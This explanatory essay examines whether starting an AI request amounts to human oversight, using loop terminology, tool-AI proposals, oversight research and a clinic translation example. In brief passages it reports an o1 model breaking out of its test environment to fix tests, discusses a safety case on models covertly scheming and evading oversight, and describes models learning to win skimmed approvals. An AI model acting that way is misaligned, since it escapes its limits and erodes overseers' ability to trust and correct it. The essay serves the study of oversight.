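# Human-started but unreviewed: AI request volume and what it means for oversight

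## What it means to start an AI request and what it means to review one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, that people watch what AI systems produce and can step in when something goes wrong. Most AI systems the public now uses rely on language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. People use these models through chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude and, often without noticing, through other software that calls on a model in the background. The major services answer billions of requests a day. A person starts most of these requests, either by typing them or by setting up the software that sends them, but the people responsible for checking outputs read only a few, and many outputs have no reader. Whether starting a request counts as partly overseeing it depends on what "starting" and "overseeing" mean, and writers on AI use both words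 loosely.

### One request, from prompt to use

A request, or call, consists of one input to an AI model, known as the prompt, and the output the model returns. The model processes text in tokens, chunks that can be as short as a character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English: a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that one of its tokens is about 3.5 characters. The requester is the person or organisation on whose behalf the request is sent.

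Suppose a clinic has to tell a patient who reads only Portuguese to stop taking a blood thinner five days before an operation. A clerk pastes the 300-word English letter into a chat service and asks for a translation. The service splits the letter into roughly 400 tokens, and the model generates new tokens, which appear on the clerk's screen as Portuguese text. That text may be only part of what the model generated, because some models work through a task before they answer, and OpenAI notes that their output can include internal reasoning that the user does not see.

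A clerk at a clinic uses AI to translate a patient's instructions, then prints the translation and posts it. The clinic is the requester, although the clerk did the typing. The request ends when the translation appears on the screen, before anyone has used it. If "five days" has become "one day", the mistake does no harm until the patient follows the instruction, so there is still time to catch it between output and use.

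A year later the clinic stops pasting in letters by hand. Its appointment software now sends each new letter to the model overnight through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's services, and passes the translation to a printer. Such a request can be very simple. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* gives sample code that names a model, caps the reply at 1,024 tokens and supplies one message, labelled "user", with an instruction to process a large document. Software can attach that label without anyone present. The clinic's overnight requests are programmatic, meaning that no person types or watches when they are sent. An engineer started them in the sense that he or she set up the software, but has never seen any of the letters.

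### Four things that "a human is involved" can mean

A clinic manager who has to say whether a human is involved in the translations could truthfully answer yes on four quite different grounds.

Someone starts each request. The clerk does this by pasting in a letter, which takes no Portuguese, and the engineer does it by configuring the software. Starting a request, or initiation, always comes before the output exists. The clerk can word the prompt carefully and tell the model to leave every number unchanged, which may well make a good translation more likely, but the clerk can't judge the translation at that point because it doesn't exist yet.

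Someone may also read the output, which requires knowing Portuguese. A clerk who only notices that the text looks Portuguese has not checked the instruction about the blood thinner. For oversight, review means reading an output closely enough to judge it, with the power to stop or correct what follows. A bilingual nurse who compares the two versions before the letter goes out, and who can hold it back, is reviewing it. If a bilingual temp spots the mistake but has nobody to tell, the letter has been read but not reviewed.

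Approving an action is also different from reviewing it. The software might hold each night's letters until a supervisor presses a button to release them. The supervisor can stop the letters from going out, but can also release them without reading any. Review can also happen without approval, as when an auditor reads through last month's letters.

Finally, someone can set the rules for a whole class of requests. The clinic's director might decide that the model may translate appointment reminders, but that anything mentioning medicine goes to a human translator. That decision covers thousands of letters without the director looking at any of them, and it would have kept the blood-thinner letter away from the model. Hospitals that use AI to read scans work at both levels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who overrides the AI's output on a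 case and a governance committee that limits the AI to certain groups of patients.

One person can do several of these things, and chat services encourage it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that commercial chat providers disclose that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check the responses, which blurs the line between user and overseer. The clerk at the chat window therefore starts the request and is also the only person placed to review it. This makes it easy to mistake the clerk's presence for a check, even though a clerk who doesn't know Portuguese can start the request but can't review the response.

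### In, on and over the loop

Human involvement is usually described in terms of a loop. The word comes from control engineering, where sensors send readings to a controller, the controller drives a motor or other actuator, and the sensors measure the result. The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The End of the Loop* that a 1965 review written for NASA already sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop.

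Later writers still cite definitions from the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts by itself, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission applies similar terms to civilian AI in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. There, a doctor who consults an AI about possible diagnoses but makes the final decision is in the loop, while a driver who can change a navigation system's planned route is on the loop.

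The meaning of "over the loop" varies. PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop". Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, distinguishes the two and reserves "over" for someone who has strategic oversight but lacks detailed control. The separate meaning is more useful because it gives rule-setting its own category. It is close to what the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* call "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as humans holding ultimate authority over the system. At the clinic, a nurse who must sign every letter is in the loop, a supervisor who watches the letters print and can halt the machine is on the loop, and the director who decides which letters the model may translate is over the loop.

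*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and they can divert or stop it. The test is what happens when the person does nothing. For example, the person is a gate if a letter waits in the tray until they act, and a switch if it goes out anyway.

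Baum and Laux also sort people on the loop by when they can act. A supervisor at the printer can stop a letter before it is posted. Someone who audits posted letters each week can change only future letters, and someone who sets rules beforehand can limit what the system may do but doesn't intervene in individual outputs. The distinction depends on whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. Someone who checks a batch held for three days is therefore in the same category as the supervisor at the printer, while someone who audits letters an hour after posting is not.

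The clerk who merely starts a request is a gate under the causal test, because there would be no translation without the clerk. Similarly, Baum and Laux say that if a self-driving car needs a human to set its destination, the driver is in the loop for choosing the destination and on the loop for the driving. In their account, being a gate does not by itself make someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

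The older definition of "human in the loop" from the weapons debate, "only with a human command", leaves out when the command is given. In the weapons that Human Rights Watch had in view, the command came after the machine had reported what it found. The South Korean SGR-1 sentry robot, for example, senses a person in the Demilitarized Zone and warns a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire. A chat user gives the command before the model has produced anything. A typed prompt would still seem to satisfy the definition, so the phrase can be applied to chat even when no human reviews the model's work.

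Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process the loop covers. Principles into Practice gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out how to intercept it. There is a human in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. DiNapoli makes the same point about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car as a whole, but is on the loop, only monitoring, if the process is managing speed and distance.

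The standard terms do not settle whether a person who starts something and then leaves it to run is in, on or out of the loop. DiNapoli considers a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for unmanned aircraft flying alongside, a case very similar to typing a prompt. DiNapoli suggests that an American football coordinator who calls a play is probably not in the play, so it is tempting to place the pilot on the loop. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

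### Why the question arises

A common argument for the safety of present AI systems is that they are tools, because they act only when someone asks them to. If that is right, the safety claim depends largely on the person who asks, and it matters what that person does afterwards. Vaguer assurances of safety also rely on human involvement. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that people increasingly use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without making clear what the human does or whether it has any effect. The paper compares this "humanwashing" to greenwashing, making a product look kinder to the environment than it is.

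Published definitions of control and oversight give some support to each side. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on the literature on company boards to define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Initiating is the first of the four powers listed. The same literature defines oversight as monitoring the activities of others rather than acting directly. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for European Union institutions, defines human oversight as requiring at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its definition does not mention starting a request.

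Grab, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore, told PDPC that its AI had to make over 5,000 trip allocations every minute. A passenger starts each allocation by booking a ride, but Grab did not count passengers as overseers. It classed the system as human-out-of-the-loop, reasoning that nobody could review allocations at that speed and that a poor one seldom endangers anyone. It did keep the model as a whole under continuous review.

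Not everyone would classify the case as Grab did, and three views divide the field:

- Starting is control: an AI model produces nothing until a person, or software that a person set up, sends it a request, so people control it by deciding what to ask and when.
- Unreviewed means not overseen: if nobody with the power to stop or correct what follows reads an output closely enough to judge it, no human has overseen that request, whoever started it.
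- Sampling and screening are enough: people can oversee a stream of requests without reading all of it, by reviewing a chosen fraction themselves and having software read every item and block the bad ones or pass them on to a person.

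## The view that starting each request is a form of control

The best support for the view that starting each request is a form of control comes from three proposals for making powerful AI safe by building systems that answer questions and leave action to others, though the view has no founding text. Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" in 2012, Eric Drexler proposed "AI services" in 2019, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025. They all describe systems that respond to requests, and the view builds on that, but none of them claims that asking the question is what makes the system safe.

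### A tool displays its plan

Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design a safe superintelligent agent. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the group had overlooked a safer kind of machine, such as Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the user to "consider, use and export or discard".

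In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, the likely outcomes and other high-scoring options. Karnofsky argued that programmers can write "display" in place of "execute" wherever they can separate calculating from executing, and that nearly all software of the time allowed this. He expected such a tool to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first, but not to have an overall aim that it could advance by tricking the user.

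He had sketched the program a year earlier in an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In the sketch, a function takes the user's input and determines what the user wants. The program then loops through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the best one. A person supplies the goal at the start and receives the report at the end, and the view that starting a request is a form of control relies on the first of these roles.

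### Services on demand and a predictor without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own. He points out that most AI in use provides a service. His model of a safe service is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned one text into another. A translator could draw on a superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still have nothing left to pursue after finishing the page. Drexler thinks people borrow from biology when they assume that an AI must exist continuously, as an animal does, because software can start on demand.

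In Drexler's account, complex services also call on narrower ones, so a request may come from a program several steps away from any person. His case for safety therefore rests on the task being bounded in scope and time, whether a person or a program sends it. He admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want a system with no goals, which they describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which estimates how probable an answer is given a question and its context. Its training rewards accurate explanation and does not depend on how its answers affect the world, so the system should have no incentive to steer events. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this an architectural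 bet on channelling growing ability into explanation and prediction rather than open-ended agency.

That bet does not depend on who asks the questions. Bengio and colleagues say that a human or another AI may query the system, and they propose using it as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if it is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The software around the agent queries the predictor without anyone typing the question. A later formal argument for the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

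Tallinn had put a sharper version of this worry to Karnofsky in 2011. Suppose someone connects a trivial "master" program to a powerful question-answering system. The program repeatedly asks which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them. The system only answers questions, yet the result is a catastrophe. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the owner wires it up, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Wiring a model up to other software has since become both easy and tempting. The clinic's overnight translation software is a small, harmless example of a master program.

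### What a typed prompt establishes

The view is strongest when a person types the request. It then seems that the system is idle unless someone asks, that a particular person caused the output, that a person chose its purpose, and that people can stop the work by no longer asking. Each of these is at least partly true when a clerk pastes a patient's letter into a chat window.

The model acts only when a user sends a request. That rules out one serious worry, that the system will pursue projects of its own between requests. But this limit applies to each conversation separately. A service that answers billions of requests a day is never idle as a whole, and any of its answers can be wrong even though a person started each request.

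If the translation turns out to be wrong, the clinic can find out who asked for it, which letter it came from and which patient to telephone, because the clerk sent the request. This helps the clinic respond to mistakes but does little to prevent them.

The clerk also chose the purpose, which was to translate this letter into Portuguese. Choosing the purpose is a real form of direction, and it keeps the model off work that nobody wants. But what the clerk asked for may still differ from what the clerk meant. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this gap with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his daughter. A person who chooses the goal may also leave the method to the model. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment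 to fix broken tests.

People's requests can each serve a sensible purpose and still add up to a result that nobody chose. The essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that countless drivers follow the routes Google Maps and Waze suggest, which changes the traffic and can make driving in an area much worse. Each driver only asked for a quick way home, and checking that one route carefully would not reveal the problem. Neither starting nor reviewing single requests can catch this kind of harm, because it comes from their volume.

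The clerk can stop the translations by closing the chat window, although this doesn't recall letters already in the post. How useful this is depends on whether the clerk learns that something is wrong, which usually happens because somebody has read a translation or a patient has come to harm.

The view has some merit, because a clerk at a keyboard has, to some degree, the powers that Manheim and Homewood count as control. Drexler, writing about AI research and development, separates three kinds of human involvement: participation inside a process, which can slow it down; guidance, in which people set objectives and assess results; and monitoring, in which people watch for trouble so that they can intervene. Someone who only writes a prompt, however, sets an objective without assessing the results, and so provides only part of guidance.

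### The requester as the natural reviewer

A defender of the view can reply that the person who asks will normally also assess the answer. They want the answer, know what it is for, often have the source material, and suffer if it is wrong. On this account, review grows with use because every new user is another reader, so no central team has to keep up. Drexler makes a similar point when he observes that wide deployment multiplies the value of each user's corrections, since the developer can pool them to improve every copy of the system, while each user encounters fewer errors.

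Simple arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose a service answers N requests a day and a central team can read C of them. The team covers a share C/N, which shrinks towards zero as the service grows. If requesters review a steady share r of their own requests, coverage stays at r however large N becomes. With r at 90%, a billion requests a day would leave 100 million unreviewed, the same proportion as when the service was small.

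Gwern expects r to fall, arguing that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. Later evidence on users' habits bears on whether they do. But r can be low even among attentive people, because some, like the clerk, can't read the output, and when software sends the request there may be nobody at the screen. The number of requests per person matters more here than the total, since a billion people could each read the one route they asked for, but an engineer whose software sends a thousand letters a night couldn't read them all.

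Karnofsky's contrast between tools and agents depends on someone reading the output. The only difference he draws is that a tool displays its plan and an agent executes it, so if the user carries out whatever appears, the plan gets executed either way. His claim that a tool has no motive to deceive would hold even if nobody looked at the screen. A commenter on Karnofsky's text illustrated the problem with a joke program that computes the best action for bringing about peace on earth and prompts the user to press Enter. In the joke, nothing is left two years later but sunshine and crickets. The user had started the program and approved its plan, evidently without asking what the plan was.

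When Karnofsky discussed a tool that proposes to collect more data, he allowed that its developers might skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. People would therefore start by reviewing everything, and stop in one domain at a time after checking that it is safe to do so. He also told Tallinn that his imagined tool would be safe with a well-meaning user, and singled out the user's willingness to accept checks and balances from other people, which requires much more than typing a prompt and not reviewing the result.

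High volume therefore undermines the tool argument's premise that a person reads each output, but not its premise that the model acts only when asked. A model that waits for input at ten requests a day still does so at ten billion, because more requests don't give it a way to start by itself. But each output takes human time to read, and people have less time for each one as they make more requests. Someone who defends a heavily used service by saying that it acts only when asked may be right, but is relying on only half of Karnofsky's case.

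### Competition and the cost of waiting for people

Gwern's main objection is that AI tools will not remain tools but will come to act on their own. People rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination and would gladly skip both the directions and the driving. Systems that act will therefore tend to outcompete systems that wait for a person, and firms that keep people in the process will lose to firms that don't.

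The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the human step takes up a fraction h of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is automated share trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of decisions. The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

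Suppose the clinic's clerk needs 20 seconds to paste in a letter, the model 10 seconds to translate it, and a bilingual nurse five minutes to compare the two versions, for a total of 330 seconds. A model that answered instantly would save 3% of that time, and replacing the clerk with software would save 6%. Dropping the nurse would make the process 11 times as fast. With figures like these, organizations under competitive pressure would remove the reviewer long before the person who starts the request. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect the loss of human review than of human initiation, which takes little enough time to keep.

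Review may also stop being worthwhile. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess has clear rules and a clear winner, and a nurse who knows the patient may have information the translation model lacks.

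Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. This second argument is less of a challenge to the view that starting each request is a form of control. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on, happen within a computation, so a model can make them after receiving a prompt and still do nothing until the next one arrives.

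Karnofsky had considered an early form of the competition argument and was largely unpersuaded. He wrote that a programmer who unleashed an agent to gain power over rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. When Tallinn suggested that rival groups would cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction, Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless group to switch on its system would probably win anyway. His answer addresses a race between a few teams, but not the thousands of ordinary businesses that each save a few minutes by dropping a check and that produce most of the volume. Events have favoured Gwern on the narrower forecast that companies would build agents. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that agents make business sense and users want them.

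Drexler has a better answer, which separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He grants that speed will push people to hand over tactical choices, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. For strategic choices, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. This seems right about a hospital board deciding whether to use AI translation at all. But it offers little protection for individual letters, because decisions about them are small, quick and frequent, the kind Drexler expects to go to machines. He also allows that even a senior leader who is short of time could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice", in which case a person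 still decides but without much review.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or even stop the spread of agents. If society goes ahead with powerful agents despite the risks, Bengio and colleagues would have a non-agentic predictor check each agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. People would set the level of risk they are willing to tolerate but would leave the review of individual actions to software.

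## The view that a request nobody reviews is not overseen

People can deliberately stop a bad output only if they suspect it is bad. The clinic's clerk could throw away the mistranslated blood-thinner letter before it does harm, but can't read Portuguese and so has no reason to. On the view that an unreviewed request is not overseen, it doesn't matter that the clerk asked for the translation, chose its purpose and could have closed the chat window.

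A clinic may sensibly decide that nobody needs to check a reminder about parking, but on this view it can't then list the reminder among the letters that a human oversaw. The view does not imply that unreviewed outputs are usually wrong, or that someone ought to read them all.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A requester who never reads the output can be assessed against each of these conditions.

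Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer who can only watch a risk unfold lacks it, as does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The clerk has this power, because until the letter is in the post the clerk can discard it, ask for another translation or take it to a bilingual nurse. The engineer who set up the overnight software has less, being able to switch off the whole service but asleep when any particular letter goes through.

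Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. The knowledge need not be perfect. The clerk may well know that AI models make mistakes, and this could justify a general rule, such as the director's ban on letters about medicine. But it is almost no help in deciding whether to stop a particular letter, because it applies equally to all of them.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. People lose it when they are drunk or badly short of sleep, and Sterz and colleagues add jobs so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An alert clerk who has self-control when sending one letter may not have it when sending 200 before lunch.

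It is harder to judge whether the clerk has fitting intentions. The clerk presumably wants the patient to be safe, but Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who is unwilling to make the necessary effort lacks fitting intentions. A clerk who knows Portuguese but doesn't bother to read the letter therefore fails this condition, though one who can't read it may meet it. A person who uses a system to get work done and is also supposed to oversee it has conflicting roles. The clerk wants the letters out by five o'clock, and every mistake found makes that less likely.

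A requester who doesn't read the output can therefore do fairly well on three conditions and still fail on epistemic access, and that failure alone makes the oversight ineffective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that satisfying work can encourage better intentions, but better intentions wouldn't give a clerk the knowledge of Portuguese he or she lacks.

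But the four conditions do not require a person to read everything. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They recommend tools that select outputs for review. In hiring, for example, a tool could leave out of the review any applicants whom the AI clearly assessed fairly. Their account supports the conclusion that nobody effectively oversaw a letter that nobody looked at, but it leaves open whether somebody oversees the translation service as a whole.

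### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have a related concern that a person can cause an outcome without controlling it in any morally important sense. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) distinguishes causal control from rational control. A person with a severe phobia causes their own behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't respond to good reasons for acting differently. Typing a prompt gives the clerk causal control over the translation, but meaningful human control requires two further conditions.

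The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system's behaviour would have changed in the right way if the facts or the reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

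A correct output is therefore weak evidence of tracking. To learn whether the clinic's model tracks the dosing instructions, someone would have to change "five days" to "three days" in a set of letters and read the outputs. The clerk can't learn this by sending even a carefully worded prompt.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The clinic could easily end up in the same position. Its engineer knows that the model sometimes gets a number wrong but assumes that somebody checks, while its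 manager accepts responsibility but assumes that the software doesn't make such mistakes.

Tracing also covers people who cause their own ignorance. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. By the same reasoning, a manager who decided that nobody needed to read the letters can't excuse a fatal letter by pointing out that nobody knew its contents.

This account gives the view only partial support, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control requires a person close to each decision in time or space. They say designers can keep a system under control by simplifying its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. A translation service could meet both conditions even if nobody read a particular letter, as long as someone had tested the service, understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it. But the account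 also requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and nobody can demonstrate that without reviewing outputs at some point, though not necessarily for every request.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over a largely automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

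One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the core melted, and the newspapers blamed human error. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had a great deal of causal power but very poor epistemic access.

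Whoever starts an AI request is an obvious person to blame for it, and companies already argue that users are responsible. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI overview falsely presented two publishers' companies as scams. Google argued that a notice telling users to double-check responses freed it from liability. The court disagreed, and Google plans to appeal. Such a notice leaves reviewing to users, whether or not they have the time or knowledge to do it.

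Professional overseers can also be blamed for harm involving the systems they oversee. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology. JOLT Digest adds that social workers who use predictive algorithms face blame for ignoring the data if they override a prediction and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory prediction.

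Green (2021) finds the same problem in public policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* compares the assumptions in 41 policy documents that call for such oversight with research on how people use these algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

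Green argues that these policies do harm as well as failing to help. Officials who would hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm feel safe adopting one if a human is there to catch its mistakes, and they can blame that human when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the technology vendors blamed the operators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

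In Green's cases, somebody at least looked at the output. An organisation that presents starting a request as oversight gives the same reassurance on even weaker grounds. But review is no guarantee either, since the people in these cases read the outputs and still made poor judgments. Results vary, and Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors. The defensible claim is that review is necessary for overseeing a single output but often isn't sufficient.

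### Why reviewers may get worse at reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They begin with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasions when the machine needs help. Agents make oversight harder still by producing plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and by repeatedly asking for permission to continue. Users tire of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. There is now experimental evidence of this tendency.

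Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the model may learn to produce more output like that, even if nobody intends it to. Careful reading then becomes even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and their evidence for the earlier steps is uneven, ranging from decades of research on automation to developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early findings from brain recordings. Critics may reply that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This answer is good for agents but less convincing for a single chat reply, which a user can judge at leisure, much as they would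 a search result.

The paper's proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and requiring experts to regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends reserving scarce expert attention for decisions that need human judgment. If that is right, a clinic that made its nurse approve every parking reminder could end up checking its letters about blood thinners less carefully. People who think that unreviewed means not overseen should therefore be wary of demanding as much review as possible.

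### The verification dilemma

A more basic objection to human review is that it may cancel the benefit of using AI. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, gives a single result with a known error rate, and the officer uses other knowledge, such as the person's circumstances, to judge whether the score makes sense. A general-purpose model does the officer's own analytical work. To recognise a mistake in its summary of a case file, the officer must either already know what a correct summary would say, which makes the summary unnecessary, or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save.

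Let P be the time a person needs to do the task unaided, G the time needed to get an output from the model, and V the time needed to verify it fully. Using the model and verifying its work saves time only if

G + V < P.

The dilemma arises when V is about as large as P. This is plausible for a summary of a 400-page case file, because the worst error may be an omission, which a reviewer can find only by reading the file.

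A translation, by contrast, can be properly verified without repeating the work, because the bilingual nurse has the original to compare against and recognising a good translation is quicker than writing one. Suppose the nurse would need 20 minutes to translate the clinic's letter unaided. Producing the AI translation and comparing it with the original takes five and a half, so the clinic can review every letter and still save nearly three quarters of the time.

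In some tasks, a thorough check takes far less time than the work itself and doesn't require repeating it. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer program can check it step by step in minutes. Programmers likewise run automated tests on code that would take them days to write.

But a quick check covers only the property it was built to check. The proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to read the statement to see whether it is the theorem they wanted. For code, Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that AI-written programs that passed their tests were often still unfit for use. Quick checks can greatly reduce how much a person has to read, but something usually remains that only a person who knows what the work is for can judge.

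The dilemma also leaves out partial verification. If the clinic wrote its numbers as digits, a clerk with no Portuguese could compare them in half a minute and catch the change from 5 days to 1, but would miss a dropped "not". This check is much less than full verification, but it would have protected the patient in this case.

When full verification is slow, organisations have to pay for it or go without. Tate and Yang (2026) make this point in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* about New Zealand, whose government hopes AI will help compensate for a much smaller public service. They argue that organisations need to budget for human checking because it costs more than generating text.

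An organisation might try to save money by reviewing only high-stakes requests. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on what happens to an output later. A summary of an incident report looks like routine administration, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Minor uses can also add up if every officer in a force lets AI shape the records that colleagues depend on. Sorting by stakes can still be useful, since a parking reminder is very unlikely to become a medical instruction, but whoever does the sorting needs to know where the outputs go.

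### The comparison with human staff

Defenders of unreviewed AI can reply that no large organisation reads everything its staff write. A hospital trains its nurses, sets rules, checks some of their work and investigates complaints. People would ordinarily say it supervises them, even though nobody else reads most of their letters before they go out. It seems unfair to say that the hospital oversees its nurses but not an AI system it manages in the same way.

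Google DeepMind relied on a similar comparison when it argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It argued partly that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found the analogy intuitive but supported by little evidence. They point out that AI systems work faster than people, may produce more than people can realistically review, and can fail in the same way in many places at once because all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training.

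A nurse who writes a letter normally understands it, knows what it should say, and usually wants it to be right. Even if nobody else reviews the letter, at least one competent person has considered its contents and could correct it before it goes out. When a clerk sends a model's translation that nobody at the clinic has read, no person there has considered what it says.

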